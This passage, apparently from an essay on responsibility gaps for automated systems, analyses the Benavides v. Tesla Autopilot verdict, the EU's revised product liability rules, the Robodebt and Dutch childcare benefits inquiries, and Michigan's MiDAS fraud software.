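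Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes much further. Before a car can count as self-driving, a company must accept legal responsibility for how the car drives, and regulators can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also creates a specific crime of giving regulators false safety information or withholding safety information from them, so it covers conduct like Cruise's as well as bad driving. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a proper request.

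That immunity would remove one kind of moral crumple zone, but it would not have helped Aziz Riad or Patel. It applies only to cars the government has authorised as self-driving, which excludes any system that needs a driver to watch the road. Most of the Act is also not yet in operation. The government brought forward a permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services to 2026, and planned to implement the rest in the second half of 2027.

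## Civil trials over Tesla's driver assistance

Criminal courts dealt with the drivers of partly automated cars and left the manufacturers to civil juries. A civil jury can find the driver mostly to blame and still make the manufacturer pay. In Florida, as in most American states, the jury first puts a value on the whole loss and then gives each party a percentage of the fault. It can assign a share to someone who is not a defendant, and a defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensation.

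In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million in *Benavides v. Tesla*. For years before the verdict, courts had dismissed many of the lawsuits over Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and the company had settled others before trial (Fortune, 2025).

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that supports Tesla, notes in a brief that the case went to trial only on strict-liability claims. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the car was defective and that the defect was a substantial cause of their injuries, though not necessarily the main one. They didn't have to show that Tesla was careless.

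Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another way the manufacturer could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Neither test requires a foolproof car. The risk-utility test is close to a negligence test because it depends on what the manufacturer could foresee and could reasonably have done about it.

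Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows. A user who never read a warning usually can't base a claim on its wording, unless the manufacturer was at fault for his not reading it.

### The crash in Key Largo

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial, sets out the facts. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee used the accelerator to reach 62. The display showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

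He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or warn him about any of them. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

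McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that the car did not stop for stop signs and that watching the road was his job. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car.

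Tesla's own data reflected badly on both McGee and the company. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which are forced shutdowns of Autopilot after repeated inattention. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his last drive, he had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this misuse but had not trained him or significantly restricted his use of the system.

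### The case against Tesla and its defence

The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, criticised the design on three grounds. First, the owner's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on anywhere, including Card Sound Road. Second, the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Moore suggested Tesla could have disabled the steering function for a week after three forced shutdowns. Third, the car failed to brake or sound an alarm for obstacles it had detected.

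The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, and that the warnings contradicting them were in a manual available only on the car's touchscreen. Tesla's own surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought the name meant the car could drive itself.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) called him "reckless in the extreme" and argued that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla said its emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. It also argued that drivers reached for their phones long before Autopilot existed, and that others had run the same stop sign without it. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would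 have been using his phone if he had been driving without Autopilot.

Tesla's argument is fairly strong on braking, but it doesn't answer the other two complaints. A block on Autopilot outside highways, or a longer lockout, would have taken effect long before McGee reached the junction. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac already confined its own driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, to the roads it was designed for, and that the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. The main uncertainty is whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road without a "copilot". Bloom ruled that a jury could reasonably conclude that Autopilot had made him complacent.

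She also rejected Tesla's claim that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. She wrote that the proper question was whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision.

Tesla said that the danger was so obvious that it did not need to warn anyone. Matthias expected the makers of learning machines to offer almost the opposite defence, that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do.

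### From $129 million to $243 million

The eight jurors deliberated for less than a day and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, they decided that Tesla's technology had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending.

The jurors awarded two kinds of damages. Compensatory damages are meant to make up for a loss, and the jury's percentages applied to these. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jurors valued the loss to Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million. The jury also imposed punitive damages, which are meant to punish, on Tesla alone.

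| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million (33%) |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million (33%) |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million (all of it) |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67% comes to about $86 million, but he was not a defendant and will not pay it, according to The Express Tribune (2025). He had already settled with the plaintiffs. They had also been willing to settle with Tesla for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded, but Tesla refused.

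The jury gave McGee the larger share of the blame, which he surely deserved, but unlike the criminal cases against drivers, it did not let his fault excuse the company, which had more control over the design. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the verdict as a warning that Tesla may no longer persuade juries by blaming the driver.

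The punitive damages matter more to the responsibility-gap thesis than the compensation does. The jury could find the car defective without deciding that anyone at Tesla behaved badly, but Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Danaher accepts that gross negligence can justify retribution, so if the punitive award survives, it will be evidence against his retribution gap, at least for people who think a company can deserve punishment. It is weaker evidence than a conviction, because the jury did not specify what Tesla did wrong or who there did it.

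### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed (No. 26-10858) to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs for Tesla in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

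*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for innovating. The Chamber says nobody claims that every 2019 car needed a camera to watch the driver or geofencing, which blocks a system outside approved roads. The Model S supposedly needed them only because it had Autopilot, so the Chamber concludes that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits without Autopilot. The Chamber also warns that jurors judge old designs by newer standards, and that a car that braked for hazards outside its lane might brake for nonexistent ones and cause rear-end collisions.

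The point about braking is reasonable, but the one about Autopilot is less persuasive, because only a car that seems to drive itself tempts people to stop watching the road. It makes sense to expect extra protection from a product that creates an extra risk. The plaintiffs had argued in the trial court that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They said they were not asking for a perfect car, only for a "far less deadly one".

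Tesla has a better case on punitive damages. Florida's Supreme Court has said that they require a manufacturer to have shown a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. Federal courts normally follow state appeals courts on questions of state law. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that Tesla had recorded McGee himself misusing the system 23 times.

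The two sides also disagree about the limit on punitive damages, if any are allowed. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied this to the full $129 million, so the cap was $387 million and the award was not reduced. The Chamber applies it to Tesla's $42.57 million share, for a cap of $127.71 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. It points out that under Bloom's method, a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages. If accepted, its constitutional argument would reduce punitive damages further, perhaps to the $42.57 million Tesla owes in compensation, for a total of about $85 million.

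A smaller award would leave the jury's finding of a defect in place. Only a reversal on liability would undo that finding, and Tesla is seeking one. It argues that the experts were speculating and that evidence about Elon Musk's statements and other crashes prejudiced the jury.

### Trials Tesla won and cases it settled

Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). The first concerned a crash that injured the driver. Jurors told reporters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car could not drive itself, and that the driver's distraction was to blame. The second trial was the first over a death. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in that case had been drinking, and that Benavides was the first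 case in which the victim was a third party.

That difference may help explain the verdicts. A jury that blames the driver may feel that his family should bear the loss, but Benavides and Angulo were only standing beside a parked car. The earlier verdicts do not show that nobody was at fault, and in the first case, at least, the jurors thought the driver was.

Most of the other cases have ended in settlements. *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway* (Blumberg, 2025) reported that Tesla settled the Banner case in July 2025. In September 2025, the company settled with the family of a teenager who died in a 2019 crash in California, about a month before the trial.

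Two more settlements followed in 2026. The first, in June, concerned the death of Johna Story, 71, who had got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around an accident caused by sun glare. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver-assistance system, hit her at high speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter had sued both Tesla and the driver.

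The second settlement, in September, concerned Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway. The case was due for trial on October 26. The judge had allowed the family to argue that Tesla and Musk misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and had found the name "plausibly misleading", according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. That ruling meant only that the claim could go to a jury, and because the case settled, no jury will decide whether the name misled Mendoza.

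A trial in this case would have been useful. Carscoops reports that, according to the car's data, Mendoza kept contact with the steering wheel before the crash. If so, he would have been harder to blame than McGee, and jurors would have had to look more closely at what Tesla told him.

The terms of both 2026 settlements with the families are secret, and no court found a defect or cleared the company. Electrek goes too far in treating Tesla's habit of settling as an admission, because a company that turned down a $60 million settlement and then lost four times as much has good reason to settle even cases it expects to win. The settlements aren't evidence of a true gap either.

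Settlements also distort the public record. Outsiders see only the few cases in which Tesla refused to pay or the plaintiffs refused to settle, and these may not resemble the rest. A run of verdicts for Tesla might only mean that it settles the cases it would otherwise lose.

Regulators can answer some of the questions a private settlement leaves open, because the settlement doesn't bind them. Story's death led NHTSA to investigate Full Self-Driving, and the agency escalated the investigation in 2026. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that glare or other common conditions had impaired its cameras until immediately before impact. The investigation may eventually show whether the system had a defect, but it will not determine how much of the blame for Story's death belonged to the driver.

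### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union has made it easier to win compensation without proving fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules, so European courts will apply both for years.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data used only for work.

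A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how its ability to keep learning after release affects it. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's robot pet is a clear example of such a product.

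Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

A product may also be so complex that, even with the company's evidence, a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the harm. The court must then presume whichever she cannot prove, provided she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In compensation claims, these rules remove much of the difficulty of proving a case about an opaque system.

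Angulo would have been better off under these rules in one respect, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. Despite McGee's carelessness, Tesla would have owed all of the compensation rather than 33%, and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

Lawmakers can prove Matthias wrong about legal liability by deciding who pays. That doesn't settle who is to blame, because a careless manufacturer and a careful one owe the same compensation for the same defect. Making claims easier to win may even leave the public knowing less about blame, because a victim who can win without showing what the company knew has less reason to spend years finding out.

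Under one exception in the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence for some products. If a company won on this ground, the case would be much better evidence for a true gap than any of the Tesla cases, because the company would have shown that it could not have known about the defect, at least. The victim might then get nothing from the manufacturer.

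## Public inquiries into automated benefit systems

Governments and parliaments set up public inquiries to find out how something went wrong. An inquiry can usually order ministries to hand over papers, make ministers and officials answer questions, trace a decision over many years, and name the people it thinks did wrong. It cannot fine or jail them, or order anyone to pay compensation. A court can, but it rules only on the claims that the parties bring, and it applies stricter rules of evidence. A settlement can also end a lawsuit before anyone testifies. An inquiry is harder to stop because the people under investigation cannot pay anyone to drop it.

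Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have investigated systems that wrongly accused benefit recipients of owing money. Americans who lost benefits because of an algorithm have mostly had to sue. Both inquiries followed a public scandal, so they are weak evidence of how often such systems leave nobody to blame. But they examined who knew what, and when, much more thoroughly than most lawsuits do.

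Victims of the Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, sued the government, which settled in November 2020, before the trial. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that the scheme's method was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they had known it was unlawful, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australia's federal corruption watchdog. In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A royal commission is Australia's most powerful kind of inquiry, and this one obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. It found that several officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme began.

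### How averaging creates a false debt

Australia calculates many welfare payments fortnightly. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the payment falls as their earnings rise. Robodebt, which began in 2015, checked those reports against tax records of annual income. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported, the agency asked them to prove that their report was right, and billed them if they failed to.

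Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. In the second half she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
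| What averaging assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | None | $50 |

Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, each payment should have been reduced by half of $900, so the system calculates that the agency overpaid her by $450 on each of 13 payments. It bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

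Income averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. It is especially likely to produce errors for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to look for payslips from jobs they had left years before. According to a lawyer quoted by LSJ, the agency could lawfully recover an overpayment only if it was satisfied that the person had received too much in a particular fortnight, which an annual total can't show.

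Between 2016 and 2019 the Robodebt scheme took more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, probably because it includes people who got a demand but never paid. One mother, Felicity de Somerville, had already agreed to a payment plan when the agency emptied her bank account of $11,500 without warning, leaving her unable to pay for her sick daughter's medical care. Canberra Daily also reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

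### What the Royal Commission found

Officials knew before they launched the scheme that averaging gave wrong answers. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had worked out by hand. The two amounts differed in just over 95% of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The same year a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 a senior colleague, Andrew Whitecross, strongly advised against the proposal.

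Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then cut the references to averaging and to the need for a new law from a draft brief for the minister. Social Services objected, and the brief that the minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February did mention that the law would have to change, but did not make clear why. But the proposal that reached a cabinet committee five weeks later stated that the government would not change how it assessed income.

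The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead the cabinet. According to The Conversation's *Robodebt royal commissioner makes multiple referrals for prosecution*, it found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had stayed silent about the proposal's misleading effect because she knew that Morrison wanted the scheme and that it could not save the promised money without averaging. In the commission's view, Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal problem had disappeared.

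The Royal Commission also criticised later ministers. According to the Goulburn Post, the commission accused Alan Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism of the scheme, which he denied, and said Christian Porter should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had.

By January 2017 the scheme was getting heavy news coverage, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, was investigating it. The Royal Commission thought the government should have dropped or drastically changed the scheme then. Instead, Social Services gave the Ombudsman the unfavourable legal advice from 2014 together with new, favourable advice, and suggested that the old advice had been about a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. In April the Ombudsman concluded that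 the scheme was operating lawfully. The scheme ran for more than two years after that, until the government's top legal adviser said that part of it broke the law.

Anyone wrongly billed in those two years was harmed by the government's conduct as well as by a bad formula. People had shown the government the error, and officials had misled the watchdog that might have stopped it.

### What happened to the people it named

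The Royal Commission put its recommendations for action against individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later trials. It sent names to the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, the public service regulator, department heads and a professional body for lawyers.

The Australian Public Service Commission reported in September 2024 that 12 of the 16 people it had investigated had breached the code of conduct, a total of 97 times. It named only two, Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, and could not penalise either because both were former employees by then. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had foreseen this problem and recommended that parliament allow formal disciplinary declarations against people who had already left.

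The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate any of the six people referred to it. After complaints, an independent inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a retired High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation began in April 2025 and ended in March 2026. The commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had deliberately misled officials at Social Services in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison.

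The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that the best evidence against them came from their own testimony to the commission's investigators. Withnell, for instance, had admitted that he always knew the proposal involved averaging and that he had edited it to suggest otherwise. The commission can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. The commission thought a jury would be left with reasonable doubt without those admissions.

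The power that established fault also helped to prevent punishment for it, because prosecutors may not be able to put everything investigators know before a jury. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising", and the Greens complained that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

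The two inquiries disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have noticed that the February brief and the March proposal contradicted each other on the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that departments often resolved such differences while developing a policy. It added that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget that year, and that ministers had to rely on the department heads who vouched for proposals. If he had asked, he would probably have heard that Social Services now understood the scheme better and saw no legal obstacle.

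The fact that a question would have received a false or mistaken answer helps Morrison less than it seems to. It suggests that asking would not have prevented the harm, but it doesn't show that a careful minister would not have asked. Still, the watchdog's account of how ministers worked during budget season makes the Royal Commission's standard seem demanding. Morrison also overstated the new report's findings. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he said it had shown that his evidence about an established practice of averaging was not untrue. The report did find that staff had long used averaging as a last resort, after looking for better information, but it expressly left open whether anyone had told him so at the time.

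Taxpayers covered the cost. Under the 2020 settlement, the government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid $112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission had no power to award compensation, but its evidence helped the victims win more. In September 2025, after their lawyers used that evidence to challenge the first settlement, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, about four times the original compensation.

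### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays a benefit in advance to help parents with childcare costs and settles the account after the end of the year, so each year some parents have to return part of it. For over a decade, the authority demanded far more from tens of thousands of parents than they could reasonably have owed.

A harsh all-or-nothing rule and a hunt for fraud together did the damage. Under the rule, a family might receive €10,000 for childcare and have to contribute €1,000 of its own. If it could prove that it had paid only €900, the authority held that it had no right to any benefit that year and demanded the whole €10,000 back. If the authority thought the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, it also denied them an affordable repayment plan. Families went deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The Council of State, the highest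 court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

The hunt for fraud intensified in 2013, after a criminal ring was found to have claimed Dutch benefits for people who lived in Bulgaria. The authority began to use a risk-scoring model. Staff gave it examples of correct and incorrect past applications, from which it learned which characteristics tended to go with errors. The model then scored new applications, and an official checked those with the highest scores. One of the characteristics was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Another problem, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), was that the official who checked an application received no explanation of its high score.

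The model did not select all the affected families. In 2014, for example, a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Officials first estimated that around 26,000 parents were affected. The government has since recognised about 40,000, each entitled to at least €30,000. There is no reliable count of how many of them the model selected.

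A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, the ministers who had demanded toughness on fraud, parliament for passing such a strict law, and the judges who had accepted it.

The authority had received warnings too. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had wronged the 300 families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same case that summer.

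Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. His party won the election two months later, and he led the next government. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), in February 2024. It found that the cabinet, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people from the fight against fraud, and warned that the same could happen again.

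The Dutch data-protection authority fined the finance ministry twice, so one part of the state was in effect paying another. In December 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million for the unlawful and discriminatory use of data about applicants' nationality, including in the risk model. In April 2022 it imposed a fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that contained more than 270,000 people, many without good reason.

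The finance ministry itself had reported the tax authority to prosecutors for possible discrimination and for extortion, which in Dutch law includes officials knowingly demanding money that nobody owes. After looking at the case, prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation. The authority is part of the state, which is immune from prosecution for carrying out its official tasks, and prosecutors saw no sign that any individual official had committed either crime. It would have been difficult to prove that an official knew a demand was unlawful while the country's highest administrative court was approving such demands.

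The immunity created a clear enforcement gap, because it would have protected the tax authority no matter how badly it behaved. In their decision about individuals, prosecutors saw no intentional crime, but many people could still have been careless.

### The problem of many hands

In both countries the people involved tended to blame others. The Canberra Times described politicians and public servants blaming each other at the Royal Commission's hearings. After the watchdog cleared him, Morrison said he had followed his departments' advice and that the advice was wrong, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*. Officials could blame another department, their superiors or pressure to find savings. Dutch caseworkers could cite the law, and the judges could say that parliament had written it.

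This is the problem of many hands, which is easy to mistake for a true responsibility gap. Investigators can tell them apart by asking, for each contributor, whether a careful and honest person in that job would have acted differently. If the answer is yes for several people, they share the blame, however small each share is, and a true gap exists only if the answer is no for everyone.

Robodebt fails that test several times. Withnell and Wilson were dishonest. Malisa Golightly, Campbell's deputy, put unreasonable pressure on her staff and decided in 2017 not to commission outside legal advice on the scheme, after worrying in an email that it might "scare the horses". Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, who worked on the original idea, are more sympathetic. They weren't lawyers, and both inquiries accepted that they honestly thought averaging was allowed. But their branch had failed to involve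 the department's own lawyers properly. The failure to get independent legal advice is hard to excuse, because it would have cost little to get and the watchdog thought it very likely that competent advice would have stopped the scheme before it started, at least until parliament changed the law.

Sharing the blame can also reduce each person's part of it. The watchdog accepted that the circumstances, including Golightly's pressure and an unrealistic timetable, might lessen Withnell's moral culpability. Danaher worries that the shares may never seem to add up to the harm. Golightly died before the Royal Commission began, so nobody could ask for her account, and it became easier for those still alive to attribute decisions to her. The consultancy PwC had nearly finished a critical report on the scheme in 2017 when someone at Human Services told it not to deliver the final version. The watchdog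 thought that only Golightly or Campbell was likely to have made that decision, but found no document recording it. This gap in the evidence concerns one decision, and there was plenty of fault elsewhere in the case.

The Dutch case comes closer to a true responsibility gap at the bottom of the hierarchy. A caseworker in 2015 who demanded a full year's benefit back was applying a rule that the courts had repeatedly upheld, and many caseworkers may have acted as a reasonable colleague would have. It is harder to excuse those higher up. Palmen's superiors had her memo, ministers and members of parliament could have softened the law at any time, and the Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept its strict approach for too long.

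The Australian Royal Commission focused on individuals, examining at length who had edited which document and passing names to other bodies. The Dutch committees mostly blamed institutions. This was fair, since all three branches of the state had supported the rule, but it meant that nobody below cabinet level was held responsible for much. Dutch politicians did give up their posts, though not for long. In Australia, officials suffered most, through public findings of misconduct, while the ministers responsible had already left that job or lost the 2022 election. Neither country has convicted a minister or an official for the harm.

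In both scandals, blame fell wrongly on the recipients rather than on an operator in Elish's sense. The Royal Commission wrote that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", and the Dutch authority formally classified parents as fraudulent or grossly negligent over missing paperwork. Recipients had less control over the system than anyone, yet for years they were the only people held responsible under it.

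### Do a fixed formula and a learning model differ?

A defender of the responsibility-gap thesis can fairly object that Robodebt is irrelevant, because Matthias wrote about machines that learn and Robodebt only divided annual income by 26. Its mistakes were easy to predict, and officials predicted them in 2014. Matthias accepts that the people who design and run a conventional machine like this are responsible for it, so finding them at fault does not refute him.

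The objection is right, but Robodebt is still a useful comparison. It had most of the features that people associate with a responsibility gap: an automated decision, many contributors who each disclaimed responsibility, years of investigation, and victims who saw nobody punished. It used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, which shows that large organisations can produce this outcome without it. When a learning system leads to a similar outcome, we therefore shouldn't assume that the learning is the reason.

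The Dutch model did learn, so it is a better test. Its designers did not set each family's score, and the official who reviewed an application could not see what had raised the score. Investigators could still find fault without reconstructing any individual score. People had chosen to give the model data on nationality, and the data-protection authority punished that choice. They had also chosen to send officials high scores without reasons. The model could flag a family's file for checking, but it played no part in setting the repayment. Lawmakers, officials and judges were responsible for the all-or-nothing rule that turned a small discrepancy into a ruinous debt.

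For that reason, the Dutch case counts against the strong claim that a learning machine always leaves nobody to blame, but it is only a modest test of the weak claim. Matthias's examples are machines that act on what they have learned, like the robot that gallops into a child. The Dutch model only made suggestions, and humans acted on them far too harshly.

A hypothetical version of the case would be harder for his critics. Suppose the designers had left out nationality, but the model had learned to pick out immigrants anyway from a combination of innocent-looking details, such as postcode and family size. Nobody would have chosen to discriminate, and perhaps nobody would have predicted which details would do it. Even so, anyone could have foreseen that a model trained on past fraud investigations might repeat their biases, and could have checked whether it flagged immigrants more often than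 other people who made the same mistakes. Failing to check would be negligent today. It is less clear whether it would have been negligent in 2013, when such checks were much less common, so a case like this might reveal a true gap.

Machine learning did make it harder for people to find out what had gone wrong. A Robodebt victim who obtained her records could redo the calculation and show the error. A Dutch parent could not check a risk score this way, and often could not find out whether the model, a tip-off or a fraud team had singled her out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in public accountability. Officials could still be blamed for buying, supplying data to and trusting a system they could not explain to her.

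## Court cases over benefits and care denied by algorithm

When Americans sue because an algorithm cost them benefits or medical care, their lawyers choose claims they can win, and those have mostly been about procedure. Such claims ask the court to decide whether the state told people what it accused them of and how it calculated its figures, or whether a doctor reviewed the file as the insurer had promised. A plaintiff can win on these questions without anyone deciding who was careless.

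### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Around 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to decide which claimants had committed fraud. The agency wanted MiDAS to handle as much of each case as possible without staff. The program looked for discrepancies in people's records, sent them a questionnaire, and then applied fixed sequences of if-then rules called logic trees. It treated an unreturned questionnaire or certain multiple-choice answers as fraud, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan.

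Many of the discrepancies were not real. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could average a person's earnings over a period, which made honest claimants appear to be hiding wages. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, the Sixth Circuit described what happened after a finding of fraud. The person's benefits ended at once, and they faced an automatic penalty that could be four times the sum in dispute. Most people learned of the finding only after the deadline for an appeal. The agency didn't answer their calls, and it took money from their wages and tax refunds. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that three of the plaintiffs had filed for bankruptcy.

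According to the 2019 ruling, a state review of 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own showed that 93% involved no fraud. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that the agency also checked about 31,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and that 44% of those were wrong. Human involvement helped, but staff still went along with thousands of false accusations.

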